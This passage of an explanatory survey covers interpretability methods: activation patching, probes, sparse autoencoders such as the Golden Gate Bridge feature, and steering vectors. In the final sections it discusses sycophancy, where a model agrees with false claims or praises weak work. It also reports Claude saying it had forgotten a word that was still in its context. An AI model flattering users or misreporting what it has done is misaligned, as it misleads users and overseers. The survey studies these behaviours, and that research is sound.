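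The patches to the MLP blocks are better evidence. Here the starting vectors for "bronchoconstrictor" stay in the residual stream, and only what the MLP blocks add comes from the clean run, so success isn't guaranteed. Restoring a single block had little effect, so Khwaja and colleagues restored about ten layers at once, five on either side of a central layer. This worked for windows in the first ten layers, and the effect was again strongest in the middle of the name.

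The average maximum effect was 0.76 at the name and 0.80 at the final token of the prompt. The 0.76 is high, given that the model produces its answer at the final token, where a late patch copies a nearly finished answer. But a ten-layer window covers almost a third of the model, so it can't single out a layer. The early MLP outputs may also carry little more than the identity of the word "vasoconstrictor", and nothing about blood vessels.

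### The last token of a name

The peak in the middle of the name surprised Khwaja and colleagues because earlier work on general facts had found it at the end of the name. In that work, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sentences to complete, such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They damaged each prompt by adding random noise to the starting vectors of every token in the subject's name, instead of using a second prompt, and then restored one clean activation at a time.

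Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

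Meng and colleagues used patching to find activations that influence a model's answer, but these activations were a poor guide to where editing the model's weights would change a stored fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 follow-up, tried to predict how well an edit would work. Once the choice of layer was known, the patching results explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

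Khwaja and colleagues speculate that their models handle drug groups and general facts through different mechanisms, but the difference in results may have a simpler explanation. In their published example, both names end in the word "agents", so the starting vector for the last word is the same in both runs and copying it changes nothing. Meng and colleagues added noise to every token of the subject, so there was always something to restore at the last one. If many of the paired names share their last word, this alone would push the peak towards earlier tokens.

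Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared different ways of damaging the prompt and different scores, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about where a model does something. Khwaja and colleagues swapped words instead of adding noise because noise may produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen. That choice is reasonable, but it makes their result harder to compare directly with the older one.

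### A patient's gender and race

The last token of a disease's name isn't always the best one to patch either. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* that patching an earlier token worked better for rheumatoid arthritis, perhaps because the model identifies the disease before it reaches "arthritis". They mainly studied where OLMo-7B-Instruct represents a patient's gender and race.

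When they asked the model for short descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 98 per cent of the patients were women. For multiple sclerosis it was 94 per cent. The real shares in US studies are about 64 and 76 per cent. Ahsan and colleagues then ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP output at the token "Male", and copied it onto the disease's name in the request. They scored each patch by how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" it achieved:

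rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The best place to copy the activation, averaged over six diseases, was the last token of the disease's name at layer 18. In the descriptions of patients with sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis, copying the activation unchanged didn't flip the gender, but multiplying it by 2 or more made every patient male. In the example Ahsan and colleagues print, the medical history barely changed.

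An activation from the word "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer had the same effect. It also worked outside medicine. When multiplied by 5, it made the model switch from "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test sentences about people in jobs such as nurse and secretary.

This experiment avoids the main weakness of the drug study. The request doesn't include the patient's gender, so the patch does more than restore a word. But the model may never produce an activation multiplied by 2 by itself. The result therefore shows that a change at layer 18 can set the patient's gender, but not that the model normally stores it there. Scaling wasn't always necessary. For colon cancer, where only 8 per cent of the patients were women, an unscaled activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share to 96 per cent.

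Race was harder to locate. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 had a weaker effect than those for gender, even after scaling. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests that the information is more spread out.

Ahsan and colleagues also used patching to look for bias. They took 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, removed references to gender, and assigned a gender by patching. The model judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often as women than as men, close to the 3.6-point difference when the prompt stated the gender. When they patched race, the model judged Black patients to be at risk 8.25 points (±5.8) more often than white patients. The difference was 4.3 points when the prompt stated race. Both methods showed bias in the same direction, but the size of the racial bias is uncertain.

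### Adding up the tokens

Unlike patching, a probe needs labels and training. It also needs one vector per example, but the name of a drug group covers several tokens. Researchers can add or average the activations of all the tokens, which is called pooling, or use only the last token's activation, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for places.

Khwaja and colleagues trained probes on both single tokens and sums. Some probes distinguished adrenergic alpha-agonists, which stimulate certain receptors, from alpha-antagonists, which block them. Others distinguished central nervous system stimulants from depressants. For each group, the researchers wrote 300 prompts with the name in different positions. The table shows the probes' test accuracy before the first layer.

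| Model | Groups | Single tokens | Sum of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Agonists and antagonists | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Stimulants and depressants | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Agonists and antagonists | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Stimulants and depressants | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Scores in later layers were similar. Khwaja and colleagues conclude that the meaning of a drug group is spread across the tokens of its name and is present even in the starting vectors.

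The perfect scores don't support this. In every example Khwaja and colleagues give, each group is named by the same phrase, and their description mentions no other wording. Llama models, unlike GPT-2, don't add a position vector to each token's starting vector, so the starting vectors for "central nervous system stimulants" have the same sum in all 300 prompts. The probe only has to separate two fixed points, both of which appear in its training data. It would score 1.00 on any two phrases with different sums, such as "kitchen table" and "garden chair".

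Nor is the difference spread across the name. If we subtract one sum from the other, the shared words cancel:

(central + nervous + system + stimulants) − (central + nervous + system + depressants) = stimulants − depressants

Everything that separates the two groups comes from the words that differ.

The single-token scores fit the same explanation. Khwaja and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random token from one phrase above a random token from the other, with ties counting half. For Llama's stimulants and depressants it is 0.7333, with no variation at all between test splits. Suppose Llama breaks the stimulant phrase into six tokens and the depressant phrase into five, with four in common. A probe that recognises nothing except which token it has been given can then get the following out of 6 × 5 = 30 pairs:

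- The two tokens found only in the stimulant phrase rank above all five tokens of the other phrase, which gives 10 pairs.
- The four shared tokens rank above the one token found only in the depressant phrase, which gives 4 pairs.
- The other 16 pairs compare shared tokens with shared tokens, and half of them count, which gives 8.

The total is 22/30, or 0.7333. The AUC for agonists and antagonists is 0.5556, or 40/72, which is what we would get if one phrase had eight tokens and the other had the same eight plus one more. Khwaja and colleagues don't list the tokens, so these token splits are guesses. This explanation also doesn't account for the slight variation in OpenBioLLM's scores between test splits.

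In later layers, attention could help single tokens by bringing in information from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. This means "central", "nervous" and "system" can't contain information about whether "stimulants" or "depressants" comes next. A probe trained on all the tokens together will do badly on these three at every layer, even if the last token represents the group perfectly. A probe on the last token alone would be a fairer test of whether the meaning is spread out.

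### Telling a concept from its name

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test whether a probe has memorised its labels. Controls that change the wording would be more useful here. We could train a probe on "vasoconstrictor agents" and test it on "drugs that narrow the blood vessels". We could train on the names of many drug groups and test on new names that don't share a giveaway word, such as "antagonists", with the training names. Or we could leave out the group's name and probe the activations of the drugs themselves. If the probe still worked, it would be detecting something closer to the concept. Khwaja and colleagues don't report any of these tests.

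Testing on drug names can mislead because many have endings, standardised by the World Health Organization, that indicate the drug's type. Names ending in "-cillin", for example, belong to antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and asked ten models about them. The models often treated the made-up names as real drugs of the matching type, and some accepted even "tablecillin". They made this mistake much less often when the ending was also invented.

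To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced the first part of a name, the ending, or both. They then computed

affix score = (real ending only − both invented) / (real name − both invented)

where each term is the probability the model gives to the right definition. If a model gives 0.9 for the real name, 0.6 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when both parts are invented, the score is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. They averaged the score over ten invented versions of each name.

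In multiple-choice questions about 653 drugs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relied mainly on the name's ending for 206 drugs and on the whole name for 157. For another 250, it didn't reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. Activation patching traced the use of endings to the early and middle layers of Qwen and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A probe that sorts drug names into groups could therefore be relying on their endings, and invented names would make a good comparison.

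When models do group drugs, they may group them more by medical specialty than by mechanism, which is what the drugs do in the body. Marinescu and colleagues compared the two groupings in Llama-3.3-70B, using a score that runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group lie close together and far from other groups. Sorting by specialty scored 0.19 ± 0.13 at the best layer, and sorting by mechanism scored 0.07 ± 0.08. Both scores are low and their ranges overlap, so the evidence for grouping by specialty over mechanism is tentative.

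The researchers combined patching with three other methods and placed drug knowledge in layers 15 to 45 of this model. Most of their analyses located medical knowledge as a whole in the first half of Llama's layers but in the second half of GPT-OSS-120B's and Qwen-32B's, so a layer range found in one model may not apply to another.

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, came closer to separating a medical concept from its name. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, each given a diagnosis code by a trained coder, and sorted them into 17 broad groups such as circulatory diseases. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a note, reasoning that the final token mainly encodes what comes next. This is another form of pooling, but every note has different text, so a probe can't succeed by recognising one phrase. Linear probes reached an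 average AUC of 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

They then used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features that best identified each group, and tested them on other texts. In the Qwen models, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten responded to a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", 0.3 to 0.6 responded to notes from a neighbouring group, and at most 0.016 responded to sentences about subjects like sport and food. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical situation rather than the name of a disease.

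The comparison with bare diagnoses is weaker than it looks, since a three-word label gives a feature far fewer chances to respond than a full note. Comparing notes from neighbouring groups avoids this problem, but notes about heart disease may still share the names of drugs and procedures, so the features could be responding to vocabulary other than the diagnosis. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied what they had found in the notes to patients' questions, without further fitting, the Qwen models kept 45 to 86 per cent of their above-chance ability to separate the groups.

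## The Golden Gate Bridge: finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Probes and activation patching both require researchers to choose a concept in advance. Researchers have to collect latitudes to find latitude in a model, for example, or write questions about vasoconstrictors to trace that concept. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry in its dictionary responds to.

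The best-known SAE feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported finding it in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that March. Until then, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models, such as the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, and did not know whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

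### Encoder, code and decoder

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths, one for each feature in the dictionary:

strength of feature *i* = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the feature's encoder vector, *b*ᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of strengths, called the sparse code, therefore contains no negative numbers, and after training most of its entries are exactly zero.

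The decoder turns the code back into an activation. It multiplies each feature's decoder vector *d*ᵢ by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector *c*:

reconstruction = *c* + strength₁ × *d*₁ + strength₂ × *d*₂ + …

So each feature has one vector for reading and another for writing, in line with the distinction that Garg and colleagues draw.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, the dictionary has three features, and *c* is zero:

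| Feature | Encoder vector | Constant | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| San Francisco | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | (1, 1) | −2 | (0.6, 0.8) |

For the activation (3.1, 3.9), the encoder computes:

- Bridge: 3.1 − 3.9 = −0.8, which becomes 0
- San Francisco: −6.2 + 3.9 = −2.3, which becomes 0
- Golden Gate Bridge: 3.1 + 3.9 − 2 = 5

The code is (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This is close to the original activation, with an error of (0.1, −0.1).

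### Training the dictionary

Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise the average of

loss = ‖*x* − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the version Templeton and colleagues used, the second term multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector before summing. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the vectors very long.

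In the example, all the decoder vectors have length 1. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.52. A code with Bridge at 3.1 and San Francisco at 3.9 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.70. Giving the Golden Gate Bridge its own feature therefore lowers the overall loss if the training text mentions the bridge often enough.

The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. The strength that fits our activation best is 4.98, but with λ = 1 the loss is lowest at 4.48, so the SAE would learn to underestimate how strongly the feature is present. Two popular variants avoid this by changing how the encoder decides which features to use:

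- **TopK** keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** learns a threshold for each feature. It sets a strength below the threshold to zero and leaves a higher one unchanged.

If the encoder gives three features the strengths 5, 0.8 and 0.3, TopK with *k* = 1 keeps only the 5. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps both 5 and 0.8. TopK uses the same number of features for every token, whether a comma or the last word of a complicated sentence. BatchTopK instead fixes the total number of features across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.

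None of these is clearly the best. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies and found that the number of features allowed can matter a great deal. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them with *k* = 20 but only 23.4 per cent with *k* = 50. With a real language model, nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret.

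### Finding the bridge

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at Claude's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), leaving about 12 million live features.

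Nobody can read through 12 million features, so the researchers searched with prompts. They gave Claude the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge" and looked at which features were most active on the last word. The top five responded to:

1. references to the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, again in several languages
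5. the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

For other concepts, the most active features were often related to punctuation or grammar. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts about the concept and kept only the features that were active on all of them and inactive on unrelated prompts.

To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. Because there can be millions of features, they also have a language model read these texts and propose a description. They then test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in new text. For the bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text).

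The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker activations occurred on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The feature responded to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and it had the highest average activation of any feature in every language shown. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text.

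These tests show that when the feature is strongly active, the text is about the bridge. It is harder to establish whether the feature is active *whenever* a text is about the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues say they had no rigorous way to measure this. A good interpretability score also doesn't by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which, in several settings, SAEs got similar scores on trained models and on models with random weights.

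### Holding the feature at a high value

To find out what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues fixed its strength at a chosen value while Claude ran, which they call clamping. They replaced each activation at the middle layer, for every token, with

new activation = old activation + (chosen strength − old strength) × decoder vector

In our example, raising the strength from 5 to 10 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves the activation from (3.1, 3.9) to (6.1, 7.9). This formula keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the researchers had used the SAE's reconstruction instead, they couldn't have separated the effect of the feature from the damage caused by losing that part.

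When Anthropic's researchers clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then gave the public 24 hours to talk to a model with the feature turned up (*Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", according to his blog post, also called *Golden Gate Claude* (2024).

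Other features had similarly specific effects. One was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code, but not on a spelling mistake in an English sentence. Setting this feature to three times its maximum made Claude respond to correct code with an invented error message. Setting it to a large negative value made Claude respond to code containing a misspelt variable with the result the code would have given without the mistake.

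These are good tests of the labels, because the researchers chose each label from texts where the feature was active and then tested it where the feature was inactive. But a strength of ten times the maximum doesn't occur in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results, perhaps because a feature is normally active together with several related ones. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, in which editing a direction changed a model's answer through a route the model didn't use before the edit. Clamping, like Ahsan and colleagues' scaled-up activation for "Male", therefore doesn't establish how the model normally uses the direction.

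A better test is to switch off one feature and leave the model otherwise unchanged. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete the text "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The right answer is Sacramento. They set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how far the score for "Sacramento" fell relative to the score for "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the steps a person might go through. When the text to complete was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect.

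This is much closer to evidence that Claude uses the features, although Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked" and say that other prompts gave less interesting results. The example also shows that searching for the most active features can miss ones with large effects. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

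### Splitting and absorption

The Golden Gate Bridge feature may not be the only place where Claude represents the bridge, since the search for it also turned up four other features that were active on the same word. Which features exist also depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. The SAE with 1 million features had one for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two features in its place in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven in the largest one, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting. Claude's activations were the same in all three cases, so the number of features for San Francisco depends partly on the SAE.

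Absorption is a related problem, in which a broad feature stays inactive on some relevant inputs because a narrower feature already represents its concept there. In the small SAE above, a text about an ordinary bridge has the activation (2, 0) and gives the Bridge feature a strength of 2. On the text about the Golden Gate Bridge, the Bridge feature's strength is 0. The Golden Gate Bridge feature carries the information that this text is about a bridge, because its decoder vector has a component of 0.6 in the bridge direction. A search for texts about bridges that used only the Bridge feature would therefore miss this text. The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement, as the losses of 0.52 and 0.70 show.

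Absorption doesn't always happen. In Claude, the feature for the word "bridge" was the second most active one on "The Golden Gate Bridge", so the more specific feature hadn't replaced it. But because of splitting and absorption, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

A concept may also have no feature of its own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest SAE. They tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), and found that whether an SAE had a feature for a concept depended on how often the concept occurs in text. An SAE was more likely than not to have one once the concept's frequency was roughly 1 divided by the number of live features. It would therefore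 need about a billion live features to have a more than even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An SAE without a feature for a concept can still describe it by combining broader features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Open dictionaries, and a signal they miss

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model. Many now use SAEs that others have trained on open models, so they don't have to train their own, and different groups can study the same features. Gemma Scope 2, which McDougall and colleagues published in 2025, provides JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and there are TopK SAEs for Qwen and Llama models. Such SAEs typically have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which hundreds may be active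 on a token.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to test whether SAE features capture a signal the researchers had already found by other means. They gave the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B translation tasks and intervened at the last token of the prompt. They paired tasks that translated into English with tasks that translated into another language, and took the difference between the average activations for the two tasks in each pair. Adding this difference at layer 16 switched most of the outputs to English. Copying in the activation from a translation of an unrelated sentence worked about as well, so the signal didn't depend on what the sentence said.

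By the usual standards, this concept has a direction, and changing it changes the output. Yet no set of SAE features that Qian and Scherrer tried reproduced the effect. At a later layer, by contrast, they found that the features clearly distinguished between related target languages, but interventions at the last token didn't change which language the model chose.

The signal for English may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, which no edit to the features can change. A different SAE might capture the signal, but the result means that a thorough search through a good dictionary can miss something the model uses.

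### Training the same dictionary twice

If features are units of the model rather than products of the SAE, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. A number called the seed determines the random values that an SAE's vectors start with. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different features, according to Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

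To make such comparisons, researchers pair each feature in one dictionary with one in the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Then they count the pairs whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues used this method to test the effect of the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of the features had a close match in the reference after training on 5 million tokens, compared with 29 per cent after 50 million.

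By most other measures, the SAEs trained on less data were nearly as good. Even with the smallest sample, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. In many settings, a language model's descriptions of the features were more accurate for the smaller samples. So a dictionary can have sensible labels and good reconstructions and still consist mostly of features that another run wouldn't find. This is a problem for anyone who trains one SAE and then says that a model "has a feature" for some concept. An open dictionary doesn't solve it, since all studies that use Gemma Scope 2 depend on the same training runs.

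The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little information and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. A region of activation space would then be reproducible even where the individual features aren't, much as two people can draw axes at different angles on a sheet of paper and still describe the same sheet.

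Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that language models may really have a fixed set of basic features, which SAEs recover in order of how common they are. In their example, someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save a word by calling the scene a "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word, such as "nosidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" soon become the better choice.

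The mathematical version assumes that every activation is a sum of at most *K* basic features and that these occur in varied enough combinations. Peng and colleagues prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* features. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the basic features should still recover the most common ones if it has the right sparsity.

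If this is correct, many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Broad features that disappear through splitting should eventually come back as well. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had a match in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0 and at most 15 per cent.
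- In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the two largest sizes were the best at recovering both broad and narrow concepts. Some broad concepts did become harder to find as the SAE grew and then easier again.

This is good evidence against the view that features simply break into ever smaller pieces as the dictionary grows. But Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and the residual stream of a chat model may behave differently. Their SAEs were also far smaller than those for Claude, so we can't tell from the results whether San Francisco would become a single feature again.

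Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspect that the encoder is at fault. A standard encoder computes all the strengths in one step, with the same formula for every activation, and these strengths aren't always the best code that the dictionary allows. They showed this on artificial data, where the true features and strengths are known. For a standard SAE with 3,072 features, they kept the learned dictionary and searched for the best code for each activation separately, which raised the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the dictionary was mostly wrong, and a better code hardly helped.

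They therefore dropped the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, finds the best code for each activation throughout training, corrects the strengths for shrinkage, and then updates the dictionary. It recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings. On real activations from two vision models and two language models, agreement between runs with different seeds exceeded the average for six kinds of SAE by 17.6 per cent for the dictionary and 35.9 per cent for the strengths.

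Comparing with the best of the six would be more informative than comparing with their average. Solving a separate problem for each activation also takes more computation. Agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that the features are real. Agreement and real features went together closely in the artificial data, but Choi and colleagues built that data by adding up a few vectors from a dictionary, and it is disputed whether a language model's activations have this structure.

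### SAE features against ordinary probes

If we already know which concept we want and have labelled examples of it, we could train a linear probe on either the activations or the strengths of the SAE features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two in 2025. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAE features appeared to have an advantage when the probe combined information from all the tokens in a text. The advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes trained on activations combine tokens too, by learning how much weight to give each one.

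How much SAEs seem to help therefore depends on what they are compared with. A 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features did better than ordinary probes, but those probes used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not fully explain why the two studies' results differ, because we could only tell if the studies used the same model, data and classifier.

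An SAE also seems unlikely to help much here, because a feature's strength is a dot product with the activation plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. A linear probe can compute the same sum, and it can also use the parts of the activation that the SAE loses.

But an SAE has an advantage when examples are scarce, because it has already learned from a huge number of activations. Templeton and colleagues computed differences of means from the few prompts they had used to find certain features. In most cases, pushing Claude along these directions didn't have the expected effect, even where clamping the feature did. The researchers also couldn't tell what the directions stood for from the texts that activated them most. An SAE doesn't necessarily keep the advantage when there is more data. In a benchmark on controlling the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Lamsiyah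 and colleagues discuss, an ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 and a version built from SAE features scored 42.3, though at different layers.

Defenders of SAEs reply that this is the wrong comparison, because an SAE can suggest concepts that nobody was looking for, while a probe can find only those that somebody thought to label. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this point, citing a 2025 paper by Peng and others.

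In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said it had, but a transformer can't forget a word that is still in its context. They found that one of the features active just before the answer represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget it. Probably no one would have collected labelled examples of dilemmas to study this behaviour.

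The Othello model, which represents stones as "my" and "your", offers another argument for dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues point out that using an SAE wouldn't have required researchers to assume that the colours mattered. But they also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi, in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model. Failing to find a feature with an SAE is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. When an SAE does find a feature that suggests a concept, a researcher can collect labels and check it with a probe and with patching.

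### Single neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAEs' features were just copies of neurons in earlier layers. Of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any of those neurons. They also inspected 50 random neurons by hand and found that these typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

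In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that most single neurons in large models already have one main job. If he is right, researchers may have given up on neurons too early. Neurons have an advantage over SAE features because they are part of the model and don't change when somebody trains another SAE.

However, his figure of 90 per cent is not comparable with earlier ones, because any such figure depends on what counts as a main job. A neuron that activates strongly on bridges and weakly on dental work has one main job if we look only at its strongest activations, and two if we look at all of them. The claim is also compatible with the low correlations in Claude. Even if every neuron had one main job, a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge could still depend on many neurons at once, and finding that combination would take a probe or a dictionary.

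## Sycophancy and other traits: changing behaviour with steering vectors

Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour by holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a high value, but first had to train an SAE and find the feature. A researcher who already knows which concept to change can skip both steps and compute a steering vector from labelled pairs of examples, sometimes fewer than a hundred.

Researchers have built steering vectors for topics, writing styles and personality traits. A common test case is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false claim or praising weak work.

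### From pairs of answers to a vector

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the trait. For example, a user might write that the Great Wall of China is surely visible from the Moon and ask whether the model agrees, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". The researcher runs the model on each question twice, once with each answer attached, and saves the activation at the answer's token each time. The steering vector is the average difference between the two activations across all the questions.

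Here is an example with two questions and activations of two numbers:

| Question | Sycophantic answer | Honest answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Average | (5.5, 5) | (2.5, 1) | (3, 4) |

The average of the differences is the same as the difference of the averages, hence the name "difference of means". The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and researchers often divide by the length to get a vector *v* of length 1, here (0.6, 0.8). While the model runs, they then compute

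new activation = old activation + α × *v*

where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (5, 5). With α = −5 it becomes (−1, −3), which should make the model less sycophantic.

The same vector can also measure the trait. The dot product of an activation with *v*, called its projection, is 2 for (2, 1) and 7 for (5, 5). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses projections to study where sycophancy comes from. It first checks that a sycophancy vector can make the model both more and less sycophantic, then projects the data from each training stage onto the vector to see which stage activates it most.

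What the vector represents depends on the pairs. If A were always the sycophantic answer, the vector would include the difference between the tokens "A" and "B", so Tan and colleagues randomise which letter marks the sycophantic answer. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) instead makes both texts in a pair end with the same token and reads the activation just before it.

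*THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that comparing two answers may still mix sycophancy with the content of the answer. It instead keeps the answer fixed and compares a question in which the user states a belief with the same question without the belief. But the resulting vector is ambiguous too, because a model can represent the user's belief without changing its answer to match.

### Layer, tokens and strength

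Researchers usually choose a layer by trying each one on held-out questions. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer hardly varied between traits, and chose layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

Researchers agree less about which tokens to steer. Some add the vector at every token and others only at the last one. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector only to the newest token at each step of the answer worked better than adding it to every prompt token or to the whole text.

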